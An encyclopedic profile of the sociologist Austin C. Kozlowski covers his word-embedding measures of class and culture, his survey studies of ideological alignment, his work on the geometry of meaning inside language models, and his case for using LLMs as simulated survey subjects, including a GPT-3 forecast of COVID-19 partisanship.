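# Austin C. Kozlowski: career and research, from word embeddings to simulated human subjects

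## Training, posts and collaborators at the University of Chicago

Austin C. Kozlowski is a sociologist at the University of Chicago who studies culture and politics with computational methods. In August 2026 the *Team* page of Knowledge Lab, a research group at the university, listed him as Assistant Director and Senior Research Associate. He first became known for using the statistics of a society's texts to measure what the society means by words such as "rich" or "poor". He later argued that AI language models can stand in for human research subjects, within limits he specifies. Social scientists discuss his work mainly for these two positions, and both have critics.

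The measuring method uses word embeddings. A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a program assigns to each word in a body of text (a corpus) based on the words that appear near it. Words used in similar contexts get similar vectors, so one can picture a vocabulary as points in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where words with similar uses are close together. Directions in this space also correspond to differences in meaning. As Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline explain in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), the step from "bad" to "good" points in much the same direction as the step from "awful" to "great", and averaging several such steps gives a line on which every other word has a position.

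A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. Like the older embeddings, it starts by turning each piece of text into a vector. Many further layers then adjust those vectors based on the surrounding words, whereas the older embeddings give "bank" the same vector in every sentence.

A simulated subject is an LLM that a researcher has set to answer as a particular person, or kind of person, would, so that its answers can stand in for human data. Miller (2025) writes in *Social Science Moves In Silico*, a report for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, that human studies are slow and expensive, and that researchers can use simulated subjects to cheaply run pilots or estimate how many people a real study will need. But simulated subjects' answers tend to vary less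 than real people's.

### From doctoral study to Knowledge Lab

Kozlowski did his doctoral work in sociology at Chicago. According to an undated biography that the University of Illinois published with a talk he gave there as a PhD candidate, he studied how belief systems are structured and why certain ideas seem to "go together". His dissertation examined how old cultural divisions in the United States came to map onto present political ones. He combined word embeddings with qualitative approaches and methods from bioinformatics.

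Theorists of culture have long drawn meaning as a two-dimensional map, and in the talk Kozlowski objected that they did so largely because two dimensions fit on a page. He argued that only models with hundreds of dimensions can represent the associations that make up a cultural system. He proposed using such models to find the periods in which a whole system of meaning changes its structure, with class and politics as the test cases. The biography describes his embedding method as previous work, so he seems to have developed it before the dissertation. That fits the bibliography *Austin C. Kozlowski*, which dates the first version of his best-known embedding paper to 2018.

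The affiliations on his later papers show his move to his present post. He listed the sociology department on *Are economists overconfident* (2023), written with Van Gunten, and Knowledge Lab on *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025), written with Chen, Kane and others.

Knowledge Lab uses AI, large datasets and crowdsourcing to study how knowledge arises, how people use it and how it gets lost. The lab has more than 50 research affiliates and a $20 million award from the US National Science Foundation for work on predicting the outcomes of technology. Its other supporters include the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, Meta and the foundation Open Philanthropy. Much of its work concerns science and innovation policy. Two projects are closer to Kozlowski's interests. One is about what researchers can learn from the models of social and cultural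 life that AI systems build, and the other is about how AI systems arrive at their output.

James Evans directs the lab and is Kozlowski's most frequent co-author. According to the University of Chicago's *James Evans* profile, he studied anthropology at Brigham Young University and received a doctorate in sociology from Stanford in 2004. He holds a named chair at Chicago, founded the university's programme in computational social science, and studies how groups think and know, especially where new ideas come from.

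Kozlowski, Taddy and Evans (2019), in *The Geometry of Culture*, used word embeddings to trace the meanings of social class through historical texts. Matt Taddy was then at Amazon. In a 2024 study, Kozlowski, Hyunku Kwon and Evans used an LLM to forecast how COVID-19 would divide American partisans. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026), a work from well outside sociology, cites that study. Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, count it among their evidence that culture is measurable and, to a degree, predictable. Evans also co-wrote the 2024 study, so this is not an independent endorsement.

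Jacy Reese Anthis worked with Kozlowski on a 2025 position paper in favour of simulating people with LLMs. In July 2025, Anthis was a PhD candidate at Chicago and a visiting scholar at the Stanford institute, according to Miller's report.

Andrei Boutyline is an associate professor of sociology at the University of Michigan. He treats culture as a system of connected elements, and AI models as instruments for measuring it, theories of it and actors within it. His link with the Chicago group predates his papers with Kozlowski. His curriculum vitae lists a February 2020 talk at Knowledge Lab on gender and education in eighty years of American print (Boutyline, 2025). He also supplies the human data that the joint work needs. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) compares the vectors inside LLMs with a survey that Boutyline had run with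 another colleague, in which 1,750 respondents, roughly representative of the US population, rated words on scales such as soft to hard.

### Survey research on why opinions go together

Kozlowski's other line of research, which uses no text, starts from a 1960s finding about the American public. The political scientist Philip Converse found that people's opinions on one issue did little to predict their opinions on another, and he concluded that most of the public lacked an ideology. Kozlowski and James Murphy revisited the question with newer data, and Kozlowski described the results in the Niskanen Center podcast episode *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication* (2019).

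The study examines two correlations. Partisan alignment is the correlation between what people call themselves (Democrat or Republican, liberal or conservative) and their opinions on particular issues. Issue alignment is the correlation between their opinions on different issues. An earlier study by Delia Baldassarri and Andrew Gelman tracked both in nationally representative surveys from the 1970s to 2004 and found that partisan alignment rose steeply while issue alignment stayed low. The natural interpretation was sorting, meaning that people kept their views and got better at picking the party that matched them.

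Kozlowski and Murphy added the surveys of 2008, 2012 and 2016 and found that partisan alignment had risen faster than before, and that issue alignment had risen sharply too. Sorting alone cannot explain the rise in issue alignment, because people's opinions on abortion and taxes don't become more correlated when they merely change their party label. Some people must therefore have come to hold more uniformly liberal or uniformly conservative views, which would also raise partisan alignment.

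Surprisingly, the increase also appeared among people without a college education, people with little interest in politics, and independents, who have no party to take their cues from. Moral issues such as abortion and gay marriage had led the earlier alignment, whereas economic and civil rights issues led the later one. Kozlowski pointed out that Donald Trump could not have caused the largest jump, because it came in 2012. He guessed that changing media habits might be responsible, and he left open whether politicians were leading the public or following it.

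Alignment can rise without the centre disappearing, and Kozlowski noted that plenty of Americans were still in the middle. The new trend is also based on only three surveys, and in the first of them, 2008, alignment if anything fell. Pollsters change their questions over the years, so a rise in the average correlation might only mean that they had started asking about more divisive things. To guard against this, Kozlowski and Murphy measured the change within each question from one survey to the next.

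Kozlowski's article on confidence in science, published in *Social Forces*, uses the same idea of alignment to explain its findings. *Politicization of Science in the Public Sphere* (Gauchat 2012) had already used the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, to test the claim that conservatives were growing more distrustful of science. Kozlowski used the survey's data from 1984 to 2016 to examine which conservatives the claim applied to.

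He separated moral conservatives from economic ones and found that moral conservatives had low confidence in scientists before there was any substantial gap between self-described conservatives and liberals. Over time, more moral conservatives came to call themselves conservative, and the label became associated with low confidence in scientists. Economic conservatives had once been more confident in scientists than other people were, but that difference faded early in this century.

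On this account, a good part of the "loss" of confidence among conservatives comes from a change in who counts as conservative. The survey mostly interviews new people in each round, so it cannot show how many individuals changed their minds. The decline in confidence among economic conservatives, however, looks like a real shift of opinion that regrouping does not explain. The divide between liberals and conservatives has lasted. In *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2025) surveyed 7,800 Americans and found that the strength of the link between ideology and trust depends on the kind of scientist, which also suggests that the single liberal–conservative gap combines several different ones.

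Kozlowski then worked with Tod Van Gunten, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh, to apply the measure, previously used on the public, to experts. Their data came from a standing panel of 51 prominent economists at seven elite American departments, who say whether they agree with a statement about policy and then rate their confidence from 1 to 10. The analysis covered 49 of the economists and 241 questions, up to May 2018. Kozlowski and Van Gunten used a benchmark they call reflexive confidence, under which experts should express confidence where the discipline agrees and uncertainty where it is split.

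They measured ideology with principal components analysis, which finds the single line along which a set of answers differs most. The questions with the most weight on this line were about the minimum wage, interest rates and the bailout of the car industry, so the line runs from free markets to state intervention. They measured the strength of an economist's ideology by his or her distance from the middle of the line, and a question's ideological salience by its weight on the line.

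Economists on the whole met the benchmark and reported less confidence on controversial questions. Strongly ideological economists departed from it only on ideologically salient questions, where those on opposite sides could both be very sure. This suggests that their extra certainty didn't come from being confident in general or from applying one big idea to everything, since either should make them more certain on every topic.

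Scores on the line are stable, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two batches of questions for the 29 economists who answered both. But the line accounts for only 13.8% of the variation in the first batch and 9.1% in the second, so most disagreement among these economists has little to do with ideology in this sense. "Overconfident" in the title means overconfident relative to consensus. Nobody checked whose answers were right, and an economist who is very sure about a divisive question may have good reasons.

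Like the work on texts, these studies are about associations. They mainly examine which opinions go together, rather than how many people hold each one, and a word embedding records similar relationships among words. Kozlowski and Van Gunten describe ideology in spatial terms, as the flattening of a many-sided field of opinion onto a few axes. Two years later, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline applied principal components analysis to the vectors of words inside LLMs. The sources differ greatly, because a survey correlates the answers of a sample of people, so a reader knows whose beliefs go together, while a corpus comes from whoever happened to write and get published.

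### The 2025 paper on earnings and unemployment

The September 2025 paper differs from the rest of his work because it is about LLMs as a shock to the labour market, not about meaning or belief. Chen and colleagues asked whether earnings and unemployment changed differently in occupations exposed to LLMs than in others after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. They counted an occupation as exposed if an above-median share of its tasks appeared in a sample of several million requests to Claude, Anthropic's LLM. The earnings and unemployment data came from the Current Population Survey, a monthly US government survey, and covered January 2010 to August 2025.

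The paper uses synthetic difference-in-differences because unemployment in the two groups of occupations was already moving differently before ChatGPT existed, so a plain before-and-after comparison would mislead. For each exposed occupation, the method builds a weighted average of less exposed ones whose earnings, or unemployment, had followed a similar path up to November 2022. It also gives more weight to the earlier months that best predict the later ones. The estimated effect is how far the occupation diverged from that average after that date.

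On average, weekly earnings in exposed occupations rose by about $89 (in 2010 prices) relative to the blend. Unemployment rose by 0.2 percentage points, which the paper treats as no real change, whereas the plain comparison had shown a rise of 1.2 points. The paper proposes that LLMs made workers more productive, so employers wanted more of their labour, and that in the short run pay adjusted before employment did.

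The earnings figure is open to doubt. Exposure measures what LLMs could do in a job, and nobody observed whether the workers used them. The sharpest rise came in 2024 and 2025, but in April 2024 the survey stopped capping recorded earnings at $2,884 a week and began recording the top 3% of earners at their average. Exposed occupations are better paid, so this change alone could have raised their measured pay. Averages over whole occupations can also hide losses among some workers. Chen and colleagues cite payroll research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen in which employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell by about 6% between late 2022 and mid-2025, while employment among older workers in the same occupations grew.

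Kozlowski is the third of the paper's five authors, all at Knowledge Lab. They do not say who did which part of the work.

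## Measuring culture in the relations between words

Kozlowski's first position is that words get their meaning from their relations to other words, so a researcher with enough of a society's writing can measure what that society associates with money, schooling or femininity. The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure had proposed early in the twentieth century that words are arbitrary signs that get their meaning only from their place in a system of signs. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss later applied this thinking, now known as structuralism, to kinship. In *The Geometry of Culture*, Kozlowski and colleagues pointed out that word embeddings represent meaning in the same way. Such a model defines "posh" only by its position, which is near "wealth", closer to "style", and far from "plain" and "cheap".

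### From a corpus to a score

Kozlowski and colleagues used Google Ngrams, a dataset drawn from about 6% of all books ever published. It lists five-word strings and how often each appeared each year. They sorted the strings by decade, from the 1900s to the 1990s, and used the program word2vec to train a separate model for each of the ten decades.

Word2vec starts by giving each word a vector of 300 random numbers. It then runs through the text, uses each word's vector to predict the words around it, and adjusts the numbers to reduce its errors. "Doctor" and "lawyer" end up with similar vectors because both occur near "work" and "office", even if no sentence contains both.

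A cultural dimension, such as poor to rich, is the average of the steps between several pairs of opposites (poor to rich, destitute to affluent, economical to lavish). With n pairs, where aᵢ is the rich word of a pair and bᵢ the poor one, the dimension d is

d = (1/n) Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)

The score of any other word w is the cosine of the angle between its vector and d:

score(w) = (w · d) / (‖w‖ ‖d‖)

A word with a score near 1 leans strongly towards "rich", one near −1 leans strongly towards "poor", and one near 0 leans neither way.

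Here is an example with invented numbers and two dimensions instead of 300. Let "rich" be (0.8, 0.6) and "poor" be (−0.8, 0.6). Their difference is (1.6, 0), which becomes (1, 0) when scaled to length one. If "golf" is (0.6, 0.8), it scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6. If "boxing" is (−0.28, 0.96), it scores −0.28. The second number doesn't affect either score because it is the same for "rich" and "poor", and subtraction removes whatever the two words share. In the real models, golf and tennis fell on the rich side, boxing on the poor side, and baseball near the middle.

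The same cosine can compare two dimensions. If poor–rich and uneducated–educated point in similar directions, words that suggest money also tend to suggest schooling.

Scores from a single pair of opposites correlated on average at only about 0.2 with survey ratings of class. Adding pairs improved the match, though by less each time, so Kozlowski and colleagues collected 42 pairs for affluence from five thesauri. They included two thesauri from 1903 and 1912 so that words like "penurious" could help with the early decades. It made little difference which rich word they paired with which poor one, as expected, since an average of differences is almost the same as a difference of averages.

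### Do the scores match what people think?

Kozlowski and colleagues surveyed 398 Americans in 2016 and 2017 through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. The respondents rated 59 things, among them steak, bluegrass and the name Molly, on scales from 0 to 100 for class, gender and race. The table shows the correlations between their average ratings and the scores from models trained on three bodies of text.

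| Training text | Class | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Ngrams, 2000–2012 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.27 |
| Google News | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The method measures gender well in every set of texts. It measures race poorly in the books, so Kozlowski and colleagues left race out of their history. The poor results may be partly because "black" and "white" are also ordinary color words. Results for class, the subject of the article, fall between those for gender and race.

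In a finer check, Kozlowski and colleagues took pairs of items that respondents had clearly ranked by class and tested whether the Google News model put them in the same order. It did so for 96% of the pairs of sports but only 61% of the pairs of occupations, where guessing would get 50%. The low figure for occupations matters because they are important to a study of class. However, the survey was noisy, which would make any real match look weaker than it is.

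It is too late to survey people in earlier decades, but in 1958 psychologists published a study in which 30 college students rated 360 words on 20 scales, such as hard–soft and kind–cruel. Scores from the model trained on 1950s books correlated positively with the students' ratings on all 20 scales, and the correlation exceeded 0.6 on six of them. This is good evidence that old books preserve old associations. But none of the scales measured wealth, education or status, so there is no direct check on the class scores for earlier decades.

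### Social class in a century of books

Kozlowski and colleagues followed five dimensions of class: affluence, education, status, cultivation (refined manners and taste) and employment (owner or worker). They added morality and gender for comparison. The angles between these dimensions changed very little over the century, even as mass schooling spread and millions of women entered paid work. Cultivation, morality and education stayed close together. Employment was almost unrelated to those three, though if anything owners were associated with immorality. Affluence and status were related both to employment and to the other three.

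Some of these results run against what sociologists would expect. In the books, wealth was only weakly linked to ownership but strongly linked to refinement and prestige. It was also associated more with femininity than with masculinity, although men earned and controlled more of the country's money. Kozlowski and colleagues explain this with the economist Thorstein Veblen's observation that rich men displayed their fortunes through their wives and daughters. "Perfume" and "jewels" were among the ten nouns most strongly associated with affluence in the 1900s.

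The angles also quantify Kozlowski's earlier criticism of two-dimensional maps of meaning. Cultivation and employment were at 90 degrees to each other, and status was 85.5 degrees from cultivation. On a flat page, status would then have to lie 4.5 degrees from employment, but the measured angle was 79.3 degrees.

Individual words moved more than the dimensions did. Words' scores in neighbouring decades usually correlated above 0.9, but their scores in the 1900s and the 1990s correlated at only 0.6 to 0.7. "Lords" and "bishop" marked the employer's end of the scale early in the century, but "speculator" and "mogul" had replaced them by the end. Other results made no obvious sense. For example, "patient" became one of the words most typical of employees. Kozlowski and colleagues declined to explain this because, they said, one can always think up a story.

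Education was the main exception to this stability. Its link to affluence was weak in 1900, but by the 1990s it was stronger than that of any other dimension. Kozlowski and colleagues used regression to compare words equally associated with cultivation. In the first half of the century, those more strongly associated with education tended to be slightly *less* associated with affluence, so education was linked to affluence only through cultivation. By the 1990s, the link no longer depended on cultivation. In census data, the correlation between an occupation's average schooling and its average pay also rose sharply between 1950 and 2000. Kozlowski and colleagues note the irony that sociologists moved the other way in the same years, coming to see education as a source of income *because* it confers cultivation.

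### What critics dispute

Some objections are about how representative the books are. Researchers warned in 2015 that the contents of Google Ngrams for a given year may not represent everything published that year, and poor people have seldom been published. Kozlowski and colleagues conceded this and limited their claims to what they call the "literary public".

Researchers also disagree about whether to remove stereotypes from embeddings. When computer scientists noticed that embeddings placed "nurse" near "she", they treated this as a fault and tried to remove it. Kozlowski and colleagues replied that a model of a culture full of stereotypes ought to contain them, and that removing them would destroy evidence of the culture. Most cultural sociologists who use the method seem to agree. Nelson and Einhorn, in *Quantifying Culture from Embeddings to Generation*, describe how researchers could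 read a model trained on one community's texts as that community's point of view. For example, Nelson had found that in narratives from the nineteenth-century American South, Black women were more closely tied to the economic sphere and White women to the cultural one. A model altered to remove stereotypes might have lost this difference.

The researcher also chooses the dimension. Early in the project, Kozlowski and colleagues tried to avoid this by searching the dictionary for the pair of opposites that accounted for the most variation across the whole vocabulary. The search returned steroidal–nonsteroidal, and they concluded that researchers have to use theory to choose the dimensions.

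In *Theoretical foundations and limits of word embeddings*, Arseniev-Koehler (2021) asks whether embeddings capture meaning at all. Her answer depends on how one reads the principle behind them, that words used in similar ways have similar meanings. On a weak reading, a word's use correlates with its meaning, while on a strong reading, its pattern of use *is* its meaning, and people learn the meaning from that pattern. Only the strong reading is structuralist. The survey checks in *The Geometry of Culture* show that embedding scores correlate with people's ratings, which supports the weak reading but can't show that meaning is nothing more than use. The weak reading is enough, though, for measuring stereotypes in old books.

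Arseniev-Koehler also examines whether embeddings inherit the problems of structuralism. Structuralists assumed that a shared and coherent system underlies the varied ways people talk, but critics such as the sociologist Ann Swidler replied that people use cultural symbols quite incoherently. An embedding gives each word one position, however much the people who use the word disagree. Kozlowski and colleagues acknowledge that their models average out such differences. They estimated margins of error by randomly splitting the books into 20 parts and training a model on each. Because every part contained much the same mixture of authors, the margins measure how stable an association is across samples of that mixture, which could still include two groups with opposite views. Training a separate model for each group would address this problem better, where the groups have left enough text.

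A related complaint is that structuralists studied language as if it didn't change. Arseniev-Koehler compares this to describing where the pieces stand on a chessboard without following the game. Ten models for ten decades show the language at ten points in time, which is a real improvement, but they don't explain why it changed. Overall, she judges that embeddings share some weaknesses of structuralism and offer new ways around others.

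### The same geometry inside language models

Most of this criticism concerns models trained on one chosen corpus. It is less clear what happens when a researcher applies the method to an LLM, and *The Differential Meaning of Models* (Stine and Deitrick, 2025) argues that the field still lacks a general framework for comparing different types of models of meaning. Kozlowski has repeated the earlier measurements in LLMs and compared both sets of results with those from people.

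In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski and colleagues examined the vectors an LLM starts with. Their main tests used three sizes of Google's Gemma 3, with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They found similar but somewhat weaker patterns in Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They built 28 dimensions, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise, each from ten pairs of opposites, and scored 301 words on them. The human ratings came from the survey that Boutyline had run with Ethan Johnston, in which an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale.

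Scores and ratings correlated at 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale. The relations between scales matched better. People who call something soft also tend to call it kind, and the corresponding directions in the model point partly the same way. Across all pairs of scales, the cosine between two directions in the 12-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.76 with the correlation between the same two scales in the survey. An LLM has ample room to keep these directions nearly independent, but Kozlowski and colleagues think the overlap is part of what the model learned from human language. As evidence, they report that the match with human ratings fell by about 20% when they applied a transformation that other researchers use to make such directions more independent.

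They then examined how many dimensions underlay the scales. In the 1950s the psychologist Charles Osgood had found that ratings on dozens of scales could be reduced to roughly three dimensions: good–bad, strong–weak and active–passive. In the LLMs, three components preserved between 40% and 55% of the variation across the 28 scales, compared with about 11% if the scales had been unrelated. In the Gemma models, the first component was clearly good–bad, the second was closer to bland–vivid than to strong–weak, and the third was roughly active–passive.

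This result is compatible with the 2019 article, which argued that meaning needs many dimensions. In 2019, too, scores on 20 rating scales reduced neatly to three components, while the strongest component of the full 300-dimensional space accounted for only 3.4% of its variation. The scales people use to judge things overlap heavily, unlike the vocabulary as a whole. Finding three components also depends on the scales one starts with. When Osgood deliberately chose scales with unrelated meanings, his three factors explained relatively little.

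The last experiment tested whether the geometry affects what a model does. Kozlowski and colleagues asked the Gemma models whether they associated words such as "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel", and recorded the probability of each answer. Then they steered the models by adding a chosen direction to their internal vectors. When they pushed the vector for "winter" towards "beautiful" by about a third of its own length, the models also associated winter more with "kind". Earlier researchers had noticed such side effects and mostly treated them as random, but these were predictable. Across pairs of scales, the side effect grew with the cosine between the two directions, and it reached about ten percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model.

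In the April 2026 paper, Kozlowski and Boutyline repeated the tests in the middle layers of LLMs, where engineers usually steer them. Since a word has no fixed vector there, they put each of 360 words into four prompts, such as a request to define it, and averaged the resulting vectors. In two Llama models, with 3 and 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the scores and human ratings ranged from above 0.3 on the worst of 32 scales to above 0.8 on the best. Two Qwen3 models gave similar results.

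The match in underlying dimensions was looser. The first component was again good–bad in both people and models, but the second and third did not match well. Kozlowski and Boutyline found close agreement only after rotating the two sets of three components to best fit each other. This is a fair test of whether two spaces overlap, but a lenient one, especially with only 32 scales. Steering again had side effects. Both these and the intended effects were much weaker in the large model, which suggests that it is harder to steer in general, rather than that its concepts are further apart.

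Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that features relevant to AI safety, such as true–false and safe–dangerous, may be easier to audit and control if they share a few dimensions. So far the evidence concerns how models rate single words rather than how they behave.

### Computational structuralism

In *Theory and Society* in 2026, Kozlowski set out a general theory that fits this work, which he calls computational structuralism. It combines ideas from deep learning, information theory and French structuralism. Its premise is that the world is full of pattern and redundancy. Anything with a pattern can be compressed into a simpler underlying structure, and whoever has that structure can interpret new observations and respond to them appropriately.

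LLMs, on this account, have only the relations among pieces of text from the web. They have no access to the things that words refer to or to the people who use them, yet they write prose that suits its context. Kozlowski infers that purely relational models are enough to generate discourse, and that one can model a discourse as a system of transformations over elements defined by their relations. He regards LLMs as a "proof of concept" for what the structuralists attempted decades ago. According to Crooked Timber's *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author* (2025), Weatherby's book *Language Machines* also urges a return to European structuralism with better tools, and blames cultural theorists for having left language to Noam Chomsky and the cognitive psychologists.

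The inference is strong as a claim about output. LLMs, which more than a billion people use, are a counterexample to the view that fluent, fitting text *requires* direct contact with the world. But even if relations among words are "sufficient to generate" such text, people might rely on much else to produce it. Ladyman and Nefdt (2026), in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, defend LLMs as good scientific models of some aspects of language, but hold that such a model need not reveal all the causes and mechanisms at work.

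Reference is the harder problem. Although the models have never seen a dog, they learned from text written by people who had. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that the world leaves an "imprint" on the way people write, and that LLMs may therefore have representations that really refer to things. If so, their success doesn't show that language can work without reference, because the models acquired reference from the text. This would weaken the larger claim that meaning consists only of relations between words, but it would not harm Kozlowski's method, which only requires that those relations carry information about the world and the people in it.

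An LLM's fluency establishes even less about how people act. In 2019 Kozlowski and his co-authors warned that writers stress or hide associations to suit their purposes, that tacit knowledge and bodily habits are never written down, and that a faint association may strongly affect what people do. An LLM can write a convincing quarrel between a landlord and a tenant, but the quality of the dialogue is not evidence of whether the tenant would then pay, which depends on rent, law and fear.

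## The case for language models as stand-ins for human subjects

Kozlowski's second position is that social scientists can use LLMs' answers as evidence about people, as long as they know where the answers tend to go wrong and check them against real people's answers. A word embedding trained on a country's newspapers might place "tenant" closer to "poor" than "landlord" is, but it can't answer a question about what a tenant would think of a rent freeze, as an LLM can.

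### From positions to answers

Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024), in *In Silico Sociology*, trace the difference to how the two kinds of model learn. Word2vec learns from the words on both sides of a word, which is no help in writing, because a writer only has the words so far. An LLM predicts the next word from the earlier ones, adds it to the text, and predicts again. The probability of a whole continuation y₁, …, yₙ is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given everything before it:

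P(y₁, …, yₙ) = ∏ₜ P(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

For example, four words with probabilities of 0.339, 0.715, 0.958 and 0.578 have a joint probability of 13.4%, and most continuations are far less likely. Because the program draws each word at random according to these probabilities, the same prompt (the text a user supplies) can produce a different sentence each time. A researcher who repeats the prompt hundreds of times gets a distribution of answers.

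An LLM also adjusts its vectors to the surrounding words, so a single model can reproduce many ways of talking. Comparing two groups with word embeddings requires training a separate model for each, but with an LLM it can be enough to start one prompt with "I am a conservative Republican and I believe" and another with the liberal equivalent.

Like *The Geometry of Culture*, the new method assumes that the patterns in a group's writing preserve the group's associations. It also makes the bolder assumption that the most likely continuation of those patterns is a fair guess at what members of the group would say about something nobody has written about yet. The pandemic offered an unusual chance to test this second assumption.

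### Forecasting the politics of COVID-19

Political scientists disagree about how people take sides on a new issue. Either their existing ideology inclines them to one side, or they wait for party leaders to tell them which side to take. Polls rarely settle this because party leaders have usually taken positions before the polls are conducted. But GPT-3, an early LLM from OpenAI, was trained on text published only through October 2019, so it had no information about COVID-19. The original version also lacked the later training that makes chatbots polite and likely to avoid controversy, which made it easier to get partisan answers from it.

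Kozlowski and colleagues give several reasons why the eventual split over COVID-19, with liberals cautious and conservatives resisting restrictions, was not inevitable. Psychologists had linked conservatism to fear of death, aversion to threats and a dislike of contamination. Republicans had worried more than Democrats about Ebola in 2014, and conservatives had been more willing to give up liberties for safety during the War on Terror. Liberals had long distrusted vaccines and the companies that sell them.

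Before turning to the pandemic, Kozlowski and colleagues tried their prompts on 37 questions about familiar topics, such as abortion and gun control. For 35 of the questions, most prompt wordings produced the partisan difference that real Americans show.

In one example, the main experiment tested whether the political language of 2019 already linked liberals more closely than conservatives to support for mask mandates. One prompt opened with a speaker who was a strong conservative, a lifelong Republican and a proud Trump voter, and who thought the Democrats had been a disaster for the country. The other opened with a liberal Democrat who had voted for Hillary Clinton and thought the same of the Republicans. Both prompts then described the COVID-19 pandemic, caused by a new coronavirus, as one of the biggest political issues, and mask mandates as very controversial. They ended with an unfinished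 sentence, such as "I believe this is a", which GPT-3 completed 500 times for each speaker.

Typical completions in the study were phrases like "terrible idea" and "great plan". To score them, Kozlowski and colleagues used embeddings from OpenAI that give a whole phrase a vector. If c is the vector of a completion, its score is

s = cos(c, "good idea") − cos(c, "bad idea")

To use invented numbers, a completion with cosines of 0.91 and 0.84 scores 0.07, which is mildly favourable. This is similar to the 2019 method of scoring words between two opposites. A regression then estimated the gap between the average liberal and conservative scores. The liberal completions were more favourable to mask mandates. Surveys of real people had found the same gap, so the forecast counted as correct.

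The full study covered 49 issues, including vaccination, school and business closures, travel bans, confidence in the CDC and the origin of the virus. Variations in wording brought the number of questions to 179. The model answered each question 500 times as each of two speakers, producing 179,000 completions. Kozlowski and colleagues compared the results with published surveys, including the Gallup Panel.

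Kozlowski and colleagues report that the simulated liberals and conservatives differed in the same direction as real ones in 84% of cases, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The figure is 84% whether the cases are counted as issues (41 of 49) or as wordings (150 of 179). In several statistical tests, the probability of doing this well by chance was below one in a thousand. The comparison counted only the direction of each difference, not its size.

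Fifty per cent is a low bar, though. Someone who knew only that liberals tend to favour government protection and conservatives personal choice would also have done well, and would have avoided some of GPT-3's mistakes. For example, the simulated conservatives were more supportive than the liberals of requiring proof of vaccination for flights and restaurants, and the simulated liberals were more supportive both of keeping schools open and of closing them. This simple rule is itself part of existing ideology, so its success is consistent with the claim that existing ideology indicated how liberals and conservatives would divide, but it makes it less clear that an LLM was needed to see this.

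The prompts also described COVID-19 as a major political issue on which people disagreed, so the experiment tested which side each camp would take, not whether the camps would disagree. The earliest real polls found relatively little partisan division.

### The reasons the simulated respondents gave

For three issues, Kozlowski and colleagues added "This is because" to the end of the prompts and had GPT-3 complete the sentence. They used a clustering program to group similar justifications and GPT-4 to label the groups.

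Trust in institutions and the choice between safety and freedom came up repeatedly. Simulated liberals who would take the vaccine tended to cite trust in scientists and government, or the danger of the disease. Among those who refused it, the reason that leaned most conservative was distrust of government and drug companies, followed by personal freedom, but liberals more often doubted that the vaccine was safe or effective. The objection to masks that leaned most conservative was opposition to government mandates themselves.

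GPT-3 was wrong on the third issue, whether the virus was something to fear. The simulated conservatives were more likely than the simulated liberals to call it dangerous, and their most distinctive reason was that it threatened national security, often as a foreign bioweapon. The simulated liberals' most distinctive reason for not fearing it was confidence that government and science would deal with it. Kozlowski and colleagues suggest that conservatives might have been the vigilant ones if leaders had presented the virus as a foreign threat.

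The conjecture is interesting, but reading forecasting errors this way is risky. If a correct forecast shows that history took its expected course, and a wrong one may show where it departed from that course, then no result would count against the method. Testing it would require a separate estimate of how often the model is mistaken. Kozlowski and colleagues accept that some of the misses may simply be the model's mistakes, and that its justifications may not reveal what caused its answers. They compare these justifications to the reasons people give after the fact, which at least show what a speaker of that kind would consider plausible and acceptable.

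They conclude that the politics of the pandemic were largely consistent with the liberalism and conservatism of 2019. The experiment supports this as a claim about discourse, since one can derive most of the later pattern from text written before politicians said anything about COVID-19. But that text includes years of speeches and commentary by party leaders, so the result can't separate the public's own convictions from what it had already learned from those leaders. It also can't show how Americans would have answered a 2019 poll about a hypothetical virus, because no such poll exists for comparison.

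The result also comes from one early model. Later LLMs have learned about the pandemic from their training text, so asking them the same questions would not repeat the test. Kozlowski and colleagues call the timing of GPT-3 "historical happenstance". They propose training models on text in chronological order and saving a copy at each stage, which would make such tests possible for other events.

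### Making individuals and letting them interact

In *Simulating Subjects*, Kozlowski and Evans (2025) turn this kind of experiment into a general research programme. They argue that LLMs have learned the perspectives and styles of many social groups from online text, and they outline methods for simulating people and their interactions.

Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call the approach "validate-then-simulate". A researcher shows that the model's answers resemble people's where human data exist, then uses the model where they don't. The uses they connect with this approach include studying people who are hard to reach, giving questionnaires too long or complex for most humans, and getting larger samples than a budget would allow with human subjects. Researchers might also study past or future attitudes, or run a design like the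 Stanford prison experiment, in which students played guards and prisoners, at levels of risk that would be unethical with real people.

In the position paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu et al., 2025), Kozlowski, Evans and their coauthors discuss the three main ways to produce a simulated subject.

The COVID-19 study used prompting, which means describing the person in the text given to the model. The description usually lists traits such as age, sex and ethnicity. This can backfire, because naming an ethnicity may lead the model to draw on text *about* an ethnic group instead of text written by its members. Anthis and colleagues prefer richer material, such as the transcript of a long interview or emails the person wrote before the study. They also suggest asking the model to predict, as an expert, how such a person would answer, instead of asking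 it to play the part.

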